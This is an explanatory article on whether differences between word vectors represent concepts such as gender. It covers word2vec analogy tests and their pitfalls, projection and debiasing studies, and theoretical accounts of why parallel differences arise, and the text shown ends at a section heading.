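# Do differences between word vectors represent concepts, and what does it mean for a neural network to understand?

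## What is a word vector, and what is the dispute about?

A word vector is a list of numbers that a computer model assigns to a word, the same list wherever the word occurs. Models learn these lists from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. By 2013 researchers had noticed that in some models, subtracting the list for *woman* from the list for *man* gives a result close to that of subtracting *queen* from *king*. The subtraction seems to isolate gender.

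People disagree about whether it has, and the dispute has grown along with the systems behind today's chatbots. The claim that a neural network encodes attributes such as gender as directions in a space of numbers is usually called the "linear representation hypothesis". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted the papers that use the phrase and found two new ones in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that its meaning varies between papers. It can mean only that a certain pattern is present in the numbers, that the network relies on the pattern, or that the pattern stands for something in the world. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these claims as the same.

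### How a model learns its vectors

The best-known method is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One version predicts a missing word from its neighbours. It averages the vectors of the four words before the gap and the four after it, and uses the average to compute how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. Training then adjusts all the numbers involved slightly to make the word that actually appears in the text more probable, and moves on to the next gap. The other version, called skip-gram, takes a single word and predicts the words up to ten places to either side, giving more weight to nearer ones. The researchers' main training text was a Google News collection of about six billion words, and they kept vectors for the million most frequent words.

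If *king* and *queen* both appear near *throne* and *palace*, giving them similar vectors helps with the predictions, so training moves the two vectors closer together, even though nobody has labelled *king* as royal or *woman* as female. The method is crude in some ways. Averaging ignores word order. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), a follow-up paper by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, points out that combining the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" does not easily give the meaning of "Air Canada".

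A list of two numbers specifies a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 300 numbers specifies a point in a space of 300 dimensions, called the model's latent space. Nobody can picture 300 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as in two.

A language model here means a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, often with further training to hold conversations. It starts from something much like a word vector, then changes it according to context. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this with the word *bank*. Word2vec has one vector for *bank*, which covers both the financial institution and the side of a river. A language model also begins with a single, context-free vector for the word, but then passes it through many layers of computation, some of which draw in information from earlier words.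 If *water*, *mud* and *fish* came before, the vector for *bank* shifts towards the riverside sense.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, so a word has one word vector but any number of activations. Each layer has its own latent space, with as many dimensions as the layer has units. In word2vec, *man* minus *woman* is one fixed vector, but in a language model the result depends on the layer and the sentences in which the words appear. Researchers often subtract the average activation for one group of inputs from the average for another, and the result is also a difference vector.

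### Subtraction, cosine and projection on four invented words

The invented vectors below show what a model might learn if it used only two numbers per word. Real vectors do not have such tidy axes, but every operation works the same way in 300 dimensions.

| Word | Vector | Position along man − woman | Position along king − queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| woman | (1, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0.57 |
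| king | (4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 2.97 |
| queen | (3, −0.8) | −0.8 | 1.56 |

Subtraction goes number by number:

man − woman = (1 − 1, 0.2 − (−0.2)) = (0, 0.4)

king − queen = (4 − 3, 0.2 − (−0.8)) = (1, 1)

Both results have a positive second number, but the step from *queen* to *king* also changes the first number (which, if anything, seems to track royalty). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so the step from *queen* to *king* is much longer, at about 1.41 compared with 0.4.

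A direction is what remains of a vector once its length drops out: (0, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0, 7) all have the same direction. To compare two directions, researchers start from the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Here that gives 0 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity:

0.4 / (0.4 × 1.41) ≈ 0.71

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is a loose resemblance in two dimensions, but it would be a striking one in hundreds of dimensions, where two directions picked at random nearly always form an angle close to 90 degrees.

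Projection measures how far a vector reaches along a given direction. It is the dot product of the vector with any vector that has that direction, divided by the second vector's length. The last two columns of the table show each word's projection along man − woman and king − queen. The male words land above zero along man − woman and the female words land below, so a single cutoff sorts all four. No cutoff works along king − queen, because *queen*, at 1.56, lands higher than *man*, at 0.85. Both differences subtract a female word from a male word, but only man − woman sorts these words by gender, so a claim about "the" gender direction has to specify how that direction was obtained.

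Cosines can also differ between models that behave identically. Imagine a second model whose vectors are the same except that every first number is ten times as large, and whose later computations divide that number by ten before using it. Its behavior is unchanged, but king − queen is now (10, 1), and its cosine with man − woman has fallen from 0.71 to about 0.10. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in general form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Stretching a space can change every angle and length in it, but two differences that were exactly equal remain equal. We can therefore learn something about a model from a cosine only if we assume which stretches merely change the units. How far a network can be stretched without changing its behavior depends on which part of it is stretched.

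Yao and colleagues also distinguish a difference vector from a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from a model's activations. A difference vector describes a movement through the space, while a simple probe is a set of weights for scoring points in it. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. In the stretched model, the first number of the difference vector is ten times larger, but a probe's first weight would have to be ten times smaller for the probe to give the same scores.

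### Vehicle and content

The arithmetic so far concerns numbers inside a model, whereas gender is a property of people and of words. Philosophers call the internal state that represents something the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". When a printed line on a paper map represents a river, the line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

The interpretability literature, which studies how neural networks work inside, tends to use the word "feature" both for a representation inside the network and for what it represents. A "gender feature" may therefore be a direction in the network's activation space or gender itself. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020), writing about networks that classify images, describe features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside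 the network. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in activation space.

This slip matters because it obscures the difference between asking which contents a model represents and asking which parts of the model represent them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that these questions call for different lines of research. Labelling a direction "the gender feature" makes it look as if both have been answered. The word "representation" causes similar trouble. Engineers often apply it to any activation, while philosophers reserve it for an internal state that carries information about something else and thereby helps to explain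 what the system does.

### Four claims, each stronger than the last

The sentence "the model has a gender direction" can mean any of the following.

1. The direction exists. Within some stated set of words or sentences, male and female cases differ in a consistent way along one line in latent space.
2. The model uses it. Later steps of the computation depend on where an activation lies along that line, so that changing the position changes the output in the matching way.
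3. It represents gender. The direction is a vehicle and gender is its content, as opposed to some other thing that happens to go along with gender.
4. The model has the concept of gender. It can do with the direction, and with whatever else it has, the things that a concept allows its owner to do.

Accepting one of these does not commit anybody to the next, and small examples show why.

Suppose that a program reads the four invented vectors and decides whether a word is royal by checking whether the first number is greater than 2. The man − woman direction exists in the program's input, and a probe could find it easily. But if we replace the second number in each vector with zero, the program's answers stay the same, so it never used the direction. Lee and colleagues think that researchers often overlook this difference between what a probe can find and what a real network uses. When a probe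 can read an attribute from an activation, that is evidence about how the activation was produced, but it leaves open what the network then does with the attribute. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard inference, which is that if a probe performs well, the model "has learned information relevant for the property". This wording obscures the difference, because it can be true even if the model never uses the information.

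If we change the program to guess whether the next pronoun will be *he* or *she* by checking whether the second number is positive, it now uses the direction. Someone could still say that the number represents which pronoun a word usually appears with in texts, rather than gender. If the training text mostly paired *nurse* with *she*, for example, the second number for *nurse* will be negative. In a passage about a male nurse, that number is correct if it represents which pronoun the word usually appears with, but wrong if it represents the person's gender.

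In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) suggests that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the state could in principle get the property wrong. She offers these three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. One of her toy examples concerns GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell, the model answers that it was the patient. With *he* in place of *she*, it answers that it was the doctor. A natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. Harding doesn't insist that this is the true explanation, but she argues that nobody can assess it without an account of what representing someone as male would amount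 to. Philosophers disagree about how to give such an account.

Researchers disagree most openly about the last step. *From Found to Designed* (2026) accepts that researchers have found directions in language models associated with semantic properties, but says that such features "fall far short of human concepts", which are structured, hierarchical and easy to combine in new ways. Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that vector-based models give a compelling account of how humans represent concepts. Beckmann and Queloz argue more cautiously that such directions can do for a model some of what concepts do for people, such as grouping together many different descriptions of the same thing.

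Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, allows that an internal state may have real content and support real inference, but distinguishes using existing categories from learning new ones. A traveller with an accurate map can work out routes that the mapmaker never thought of, but may have no idea how to survey a new town. Similarly, a system might sort every case correctly under a category it already has and yet be unable to learn a new category from examples. Wu takes no position on whether having a concept requires that further ability. But anyone who says that a model "has the concept of gender" probably has a set of such abilities in mind, and should specify which.

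Rejecting a claim low on the list also does not settle every claim above it, because the list concerns only one proposed direction. If it turned out that the model does not use that direction, it might still represent gender in some other way.

### Two questions about understanding

People who argue over these directions often want to know whether the model understands what it reads and writes. That larger argument contains two questions that need different kinds of answers.

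One dispute is about what "understand" means. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models understand language "and if so in what sense", and notes that technical studies seldom discuss the notion of understanding. The answer depends partly on which meaning one chooses. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models likely capture important aspects of meaning, because they think meaning arises from the relations among a system's internal states. Someone who thinks that understanding *river* requires some contact with rivers could agree with them about every internal state and still deny that the model understands the word.

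Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encoded the state of the board, and changing that encoded state changed the moves it predicted. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, took the result as evidence that language models build models of the world and, in a qualified sense, understand it. Wu notes that Kenneth Li, who led the original study, had presented the same experiment with an analogy about a crow and expressly declined to draw any conclusion about understanding from the analogy.

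The other question is what the model has encoded and what it can use. Suppose a language model reads a long story in which an early sentence reveals that the doctor is a woman. Experiments can test whether that fact is present in the activations fifty pages later, whether it affects the pronoun the model writes, and whether it still affects the output when someone asks about the doctor in French or asks which characters could be the child's mother. The results may well differ. For instance, the fact might be present in the activations but have no effect on the answers to those last questions. People who disagree about what "understanding" means can still run these tests together and accept the results.

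## Does man minus woman behave like a gender vector?

The easiest part of the dispute to test is whether a gender direction exists at all. Researchers did most of that testing between 2013 and 2020, on vectors from word2vec and similar models. Language models have since replaced these vectors for many uses, but arguments about directions in language models still tend to begin with *king* and *queen*. The early experiments show how far that example supports such arguments.

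### The original analogy test

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. This kind of network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. It held a list of numbers for each of its 82,000 words, and the researchers treated these lists as word vectors. They reported that king − man + woman is very close to *queen*.

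To test this more widely, they posed puzzles of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" They rescaled every vector to length 1, subtracted *man* from *woman*, added the result to *king*, and searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the sum. If all pairs with the same relation have the same offset, the search should find the right word.

The main test had 8,000 questions, all about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" and "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors, which combined several networks and had 1,600 numbers each, got 39.6% right. They got 62% of the verb questions right, but only 24% of the adjective questions. Latent semantic analysis, an older way of making word vectors, got at most 16.5% overall, and guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

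None of those questions was about gender. For gender, the paper gave the *king* example and a drawing of three word pairs. Its broader evidence about meaning came from a 2012 competition, SemEval, where the task was to rank word pairs by how well they fit a given relation, for instance how well *dish* and *bowl* fit the relation of *clothing* to *shirt*. Over 69 relations, the average rank correlation with the reference answers was 0.275, where 1 would be perfect. That is low, but higher than the previous best system's 0.230.

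The word2vec researchers published a larger test set the same year, now usually called the Google set. It has 19,544 questions on 14 relations, including 506 on gender pairs such as *boy* and *girl*. Word2vec vectors do well on the gender questions, scoring 76% in one later test, compared with 15% on questions about countries and their currencies.

### The same arithmetic as a sum of similarities

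That later test comes from Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, who also showed that the arithmetic has a plainer description. When all vectors have length 1, the word *x* closest to king − man + woman is the word that maximises

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

The dot product distributes over addition and subtraction, so *x* · (*king* − *man* + *woman*) = *x* · *king* − *x* · *man* + *x* · *woman*. For vectors of length 1, each dot product on the right is a cosine. So the method finds a word that is similar to *king* and to *woman* but not to *man*. *Queen* fits that description whether or not there is a gender direction.

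One large term in a sum like this can outweigh the others. Levy and Goldberg's example was "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The two leading candidates in one of their models scored as follows.

| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Sum | Product and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

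*Mosul* has the highest sum because it is so similar to *Baghdad*, although *Iraq* is more similar to *England*. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying the two similarities that should be high and dividing by the one that should be low (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero). *Iraq* then scores highest. On the Google set, this change raised the accuracy of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%.

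Levy and Goldberg built the vectors behind that table from word counts, without a neural network. Each word's vector has one number for every word that can occur within two places of it, recording how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. With the multiplicative formula, these vectors got 68.2% of the Google set right, slightly more than word2vec. The regularities must therefore already be present in the statistics of the text. The next section covers why they are there. On the gender questions, however, word2vec got 76% right and these vectors got 60%.

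Levy and Goldberg also tried using direction alone, looking for the word *x* for which x − king is most nearly parallel to woman − man. This method got only 14.5% of the Google set right, because it tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had the same problem with *he* and *she*: for the vast majority of starting words, the best answer by direction alone was *her*. I don't think this is evidence against a gender direction, since *her* is a very feminine word. On SemEval, where the candidate pairs are already related, direction alone did better than the sum, at 44.8% against 38.5%.

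### What happens when the input words may win

The standard search excludes *king*, *man* and *woman* as possible answers, a condition that popular accounts often leave out. The four invented vectors from the previous section show why the exclusion matters.

king − man + woman = (4 − 1 + 1, 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2) = (4, −0.2)

The cosines with this result are 0.995 for *king*, 0.989 for *woman*, 0.978 for *queen* and 0.970 for *man*. *Queen* ranks third, and it ranks first only if we exclude the three input words, which makes it the only word left in the four-word vocabulary.

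Rescaling the vectors to length 1, as Mikolov and colleagues did, would make this example work. *King* shrinks to about a quarter of its length while man − woman hardly changes, so the gender step becomes large enough to make *queen* the nearest word even when the input words are allowed as answers. With real vectors, rescaling usually isn't enough. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used the sum of three cosines, which amounts to rescaling first. Accuracy on the Google set was 74% with the input words excluded and 21% with them allowed. Accuracy with the multiplicative formula fell less, from 75% to 47%.

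Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, looked at which words were returned instead of the expected answer. In 93% of cases it was the third word of the question, the one in the position of *king*, and in another 5% it was the word in the position of *woman*. He then left out the arithmetic and answered with the nearest neighbour of the third word. For plurals this was right 70% of the time, because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. Reversing the questions also changed the results a great deal. For well-known capitals accuracy fell from 90% to 53%, although both directions involve the same offset.

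Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on a more varied set of 40 relations, with the input words allowed as answers. Again, the word in the position of *king* was the most likely answer. They also found that accuracy falls as the words get further apart, and pointed out that excluding the input words can make a question impossible to answer. For example, the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is *white*, which is an input word. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, still lists the return of input words and the dependence on closeness among the method's known problems.

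The same ban on returning input words affects the best-known examples of sexism in word vectors. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", word2vec's Google News vectors give *homemaker*, but Nissim and colleagues found that they give *computer programmer* when the input words are allowed. Similarly, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gives *nurse* if *doctor* is forbidden and *doctor* if it is not. Because the software rules out *computer programmer* and *doctor*, it is unfair to call the model biased for not giving them.

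### Are the differences parallel at all?

All this shows that the analogy test is a bad test, which is not the same as showing that the differences are unrelated. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions by splitting the score into parts. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score for *queen* is

king · queen + (woman − man) · (queen − king) + (woman − man) · king

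For the invented vectors before rescaling, this comes to 11.84 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 12.16. Only the middle term depends on whether the two gender differences are parallel, and it supplies about 3% of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from the resemblance between *king* and *queen*. Fournier and colleagues found the same pattern in word2vec across the 40 relations. The first term was large and the middle term was nearly always smaller, though its average was positive for every relation.

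Their analysis also shows that the offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one to *king* moves it a long way, but into a region far from every word in the vocabulary, where *king* is still the nearest word. This contradicts Rogers and colleagues' suggestion that *king* stays nearest because the offset is typically too small to reach a different word. For vectors of length 1, *king* is closer than *queen* to the result exactly when the dot product of *woman* minus *man* and *queen* minus *king* is smaller than 1 minus the cosine of *king* and *queen*. This can happen even when the two differences are related.

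To judge whether word-vector differences are parallel enough to count as a relation, Fournier and colleagues compared true pairs with shuffled ones. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, then any step from a country to a capital will have roughly the same direction, even if the capital is the wrong one. So they checked whether France–Paris is more parallel to China–Beijing than France–Beijing is to China–Paris. Their pairing consistency score is 0.5 if true and shuffled pairs are indistinguishable, and 1 if every true comparison is more parallel than every shuffled one. The table gives their results for word2vec, averaged over ten relations in each group.

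| Group of relations | Examples | Right, inputs barred | Right, inputs allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student–students, follow–followed | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 |
| Word formation | bake–baker, happy–happiness | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | Athens–Greece, actor–actress | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | sofa–couch, up–down | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.539 |

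Inflection clearly still scores well on the better test. So does word formation, although it scored lower than facts about the world on the old test. The other two groups are only slightly above chance. Male–female pairs such as *actor* and *actress* are one of the ten relations in the third group. The published scores are group averages, so the score for gender alone could be much higher than 0.559 or no higher. Fournier and colleagues also scored the context-free input vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which reached 0.651 for inflection but only 0.513 for facts about the world.

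A low score would count less against a gender vector than against a capital-city vector. Being the capital of a country is a relation between two particular places, so a vector that leads from France to an arbitrary capital does not represent it. Gender is an attribute that many words share. If male words tend to lie further along some line than otherwise similar female words, there is a gender direction in the modest sense that the differences are consistent, even if a step from *king* lands closer to *duchess* than to *queen*.

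### Projecting words onto a difference

Measuring how far each word lies along the direction woman − man is a better way to look for a gender attribute than searching for a fourth word. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with the word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. From each list they kept the 50 most common male and the 50 most common female suggestions. They checked whether each word was closer to *woman* or to *man*. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as checking whether the word's projection along woman − man is positive or negative.

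This rule sorted 90% of the words in the first list correctly, and 83% of the stereotyped ones. With *she* and *he*, the figures were 92% and 89%. Guessing would get 50%, so this is much stronger evidence for a gender direction than the *queen* example. The test also used 200 words, excluded no answers, and didn't require the vectors to land on any particular word.

The method also works for other attributes. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) projected words onto lines such as the one from *small* to *big* or from *safe* to *dangerous*, and recovered human judgements for various kinds of objects. In an example from the McGovern Institute's article *what words can convey* (2022), dolphins and tigers come out similar in size but far apart in danger and wetness. A single measure of similarity would hide the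 fact that two words can be close along one line and far apart along another.

But the same line sorts both *waitress*, which refers to women by definition, and *sewing*, which is only associated with them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto she − he, the most feminine were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and the most masculine were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. The positions agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The order wasn't peculiar to one model, since vectors made with a different method (GloVe) and trained on web pages ordered the occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

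The vectors contain information about which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate these words from the rest, and it was 95% accurate with the two groups weighted equally. But that distinction lies along a different direction from she − he, so a word on the female side of she − he is not necessarily female by definition.

### What else one pair carries

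*Man* and *woman* differ in more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *man* can also mean people in general, be an exclamation ("oh man!"), or be a verb, as in manning a station. *Grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, is also a legal verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule. All these uses affect which words appear nearby in the training text, and therefore the word's vector. Two words may also differ in frequency, and if a model's vectors reflect frequency, the difference between them will too. Bolukbasi and colleagues used *she* and *he* for much of their work because both are frequent and have fewer other meanings. Even so, word counts in any finite collection of text contain some randomness, which alone would keep the vector differences between gendered pairs from being exactly parallel.

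In the Google News vectors, the word *male* unexpectedly lies on the female side of the gender direction, although not as far along as *female*. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that this is perhaps because people write *male* mostly when they need to specify it, as in "male nurse". Nissim and colleagues also found that "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" gives *gynecologist*, whereas the version with *he* and *she* gives *nurse*. The first answer may reflect the gender of the doctor's patients rather than the doctor's own gender.

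Combining several pairs helps with some of this, because it dilutes whatever is specific to one pair, such as the use of *man* as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten differences, including she − he, woman − man, daughter − son and Mary − John, and computed their first principal component, the line that accounts for the most variation among them. This one line accounted for most of the variation, far more than the first principal component does for ten random vectors of the same size. The result is good evidence that the pairs share something.

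Averaging does not remove what all ten pairs have in common besides gender. If the text links women with nursing whether the word used is *she*, *daughter* or *Mary*, that link is part of every difference. Adding more pairs from the same text only makes the link more stable and can't separate it from gender.

### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove the stereotypes using their combined direction. They first took 218 words that are gendered by definition from a dictionary and used the linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449. For every word not on the list, they subtracted its projection along the gender direction and rescaled the result to length 1. If *nurse* were (2, −0.5) in the invented space, removing the man − woman direction would turn it into (2, 0) before rescaling. They then adjusted pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that every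 neutral word, such as *babysit*, is equally close to both.

By their own measures, this worked. They generated the 150 best analogies to *she* and *he* before and after, and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The share that at least half of them considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to what?" now gave *physician* instead of *nurse*, while analogies that are correct about gender, such as *ovarian cancer* and *prostate cancer*, remained. Scores on standard tests of word vectors barely changed.

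Analogies are an unreliable measure of bias, however, even with a formula that looks for whole pairs. Nissim and colleagues showed that for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" this formula gives *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife* or *gynecologist*, depending on the vocabulary size and how close together the two words have to be. They also describe how another group of researchers accidentally reversed their queries about race and, by choosing from further down the list of results, still found the biased answers they were looking for.

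Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the cleaned vectors in a way that does not depend on the gender direction. They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm that sorts unlabeled words into two groups by how close their vectors are reproduced the male–female division with 99.9% accuracy before the cleaning and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was 98.3% accurate before the cleaning and 88.9% after it.

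The reason is that subtracting one direction hardly affects the distances between most words. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Planning for the removal in advance did not help either. Another group trained GloVe vectors to concentrate gender in the last number, which users could then delete. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier still got 96.5% right using the remaining numbers. They concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

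This counts against saying that gender is located only on the man − woman line. It does not show that the line is meaningless, since the line was used to identify the biased words. It is also hard to say how much of what remained is gender. The most biased words included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding* on one side and *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman* on the other, so part of the division could be between topics such as clothing and sport. The classifier could also draw curved boundaries, so its success does not imply that there is a second gender direction to remove. The distinction may not matter much in practice. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program that screens job applications could still learn to favour men from words like these, even if every word's position on the gender line is exactly zero.

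## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction, and why would training produce one?

Word2vec learns by predicting neighbouring words, and nothing in that task rewards it for making man − woman parallel to king − queen. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that such differences should be roughly parallel anyway. The early arguments start from word counts, while later ones extend to language models and define "concept" and "direction" more exactly.

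### From word counts to equal differences

Write p(he | man) for the probability that a word picked at random from the neighbourhood of *man* is *he*. Dividing it by p(he | woman) gives a measure of how much more typical *he* is of one neighbourhood than of the other. In 2014 Pennington and colleagues, who developed GloVe, conjectured that analogies come down to such ratios. On their account, man is to woman as king is to queen if, for every context word c,

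p(c | man) / p(c | woman) ≈ p(c | king) / p(c | queen)

*Throne* is far more common near *king* than near *man*, but also far more common near *queen* than near *woman*, so both ratios for *throne* can still be close to 1.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved the conjecture for skip-gram under idealised conditions. Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word. One is the word vector, and the other, called the context vector, stands in for the word when it appears as somebody else's neighbour. In the usual form of training, each real pair of neighbours comes with k random pairs, and the adjustments raise the dot product for the real pair and lower it for the random ones. Levy and Goldberg had shown, in a separate paper of 2014, that perfect training would give

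man · c = ln [p(c | man) / p(c)] − ln k

Here *man* is a word vector and c is a context vector. Subtracting the same equation for *woman* removes both p(c) and k:

(man − woman) · c = ln [p(c | man) / p(c | woman)]

The same holds for *king* and *queen*. If the ratios match for every context word, the two differences have the same dot product with every context vector. Subtracting one difference from the other therefore gives a vector whose dot product with every context vector is zero. Because the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has this property, so the two differences are equal. Conversely, equal differences imply equal ratios.

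Suppose that *he* is four times as common near *man* as near *woman*, and also four times as common near *king* as near *queen*. The differences *man* − *woman* and *king* − *queen* must then both have a dot product of ln 4, about 1.39, with the context vector for *he*. *Bee* doesn't fit this pattern, because people write about queen bees but not about king bees. Its ratio should be near 1 for *man* and *woman* but close to 0 for *king* and *queen*, which is enough to keep the real differences from being exactly equal.

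### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires vectors that reproduce the statistics of every pair of words exactly, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot do that for a large vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the errors on Wikipedia text and found that they shrink as pairs become more frequent. Countries and their currencies appear together a median of 19 times in that text, and the arithmetic almost always fails on them. The equation for man · c also assumes that training draws random neighbours in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec adjusts the frequencies first. Analogies between words with several meanings, such as "open is to closed as high is to low", also cause problems.

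Under some extra assumptions, equal differences also imply that a measure of how often two paired words occur together is the same for every pair. Across 14 kinds of relation, analogies were less accurate when this measure varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. This supports the theory fairly well, although one of the extra assumptions, that every word is equally likely to appear near itself, is only roughly true.

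The larger gap is that the proof assumes the matching ratios. Arora and colleagues tried in 2016 to derive them from a model of how text is generated. In this model, the topic of a text moves at random through the latent space, words near its current position are likely to occur, and the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that the model treats a word's two vectors as identical, which would require the table of word counts to have a mathematical property that it lacks for real text. The even spread is also doubtful, because it would make all dimensions of the space equally important, and in Wikipedia text some matter far more than others.

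Allen and Hospedales dropped these assumptions and kept track of the errors instead. In their terms, *king* paraphrases *man* and *royal* if the words found near *king* are distributed like the words found where *man* and *royal* occur together. They proved that

king = man + royal + errors

If *queen* similarly paraphrases *woman* and *royal*, then king − man and queen − woman are both close to *royal*, so they are close to each other. One error term measures how poor the paraphrase is, while others measure how far *man* and *royal* are from occurring independently of each other. Naming these errors shows what would make the arithmetic fail. The arithmetic can also work by accident, because errors can cancel and leave a sum close to a word that is not a paraphrase. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales offer no systematic evidence that real words behave this way.

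### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer explanation for why the ratios match. It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine, royal or adjective, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Under this assumption, multiplying one factor for each attribute gives how many times more often than chance two words occur together. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. The gender factor remains, and it is the same for *man* and *woman*.

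Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. This explains why analogies work with so few dimensions, which the ratio proof does not explain. Eight attributes give 256 possible words, and in Korchinski and colleagues' simulations, eight dimensions were enough for perfect analogies among all of them. The theory also fits a finding they cite from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025): the few dimensions that account for most of the variation in real word counts already separate words by meaning.

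Real attributes are not independent, and most combinations of them have no word, but the result is robust. Korchinski and colleagues started with 12 attributes, deleted 85% of the words at random, which removed more than 97% of the table of counts, and added noise to the remaining counts. Analogies still worked very well.

They can also explain why analogies persisted when Chiang and colleagues, in 2020, removed every direct co-occurrence of pairs such as *king* and *queen* from the training text. In the model with 256 words, the table has 65,536 entries, and deleting all the pairs that differ only in gender changes just 256 of them. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion with Wikipedia counts and lost little accuracy. The gender difference therefore comes from how each of the two words relates to the rest of the vocabulary, and does not depend on people writing "king and queen".

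The model doesn't cover words with several senses, or attributes that presuppose others, as being a mammal presupposes being an animal. It also doesn't predict exactly equal differences once the noise is included. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) requires only that differences have the same direction, and allows their lengths to vary. It shows that a very simple training method, which pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart, is enough to produce such differences.

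These proofs are harder to extend to networks that take context into account. *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (2023) derives analogies for bidirectional attention, which combines information from the words on both sides of a gap, but it requires much stronger assumptions than the proofs for word2vec.

### Concepts as pairs of possible outputs

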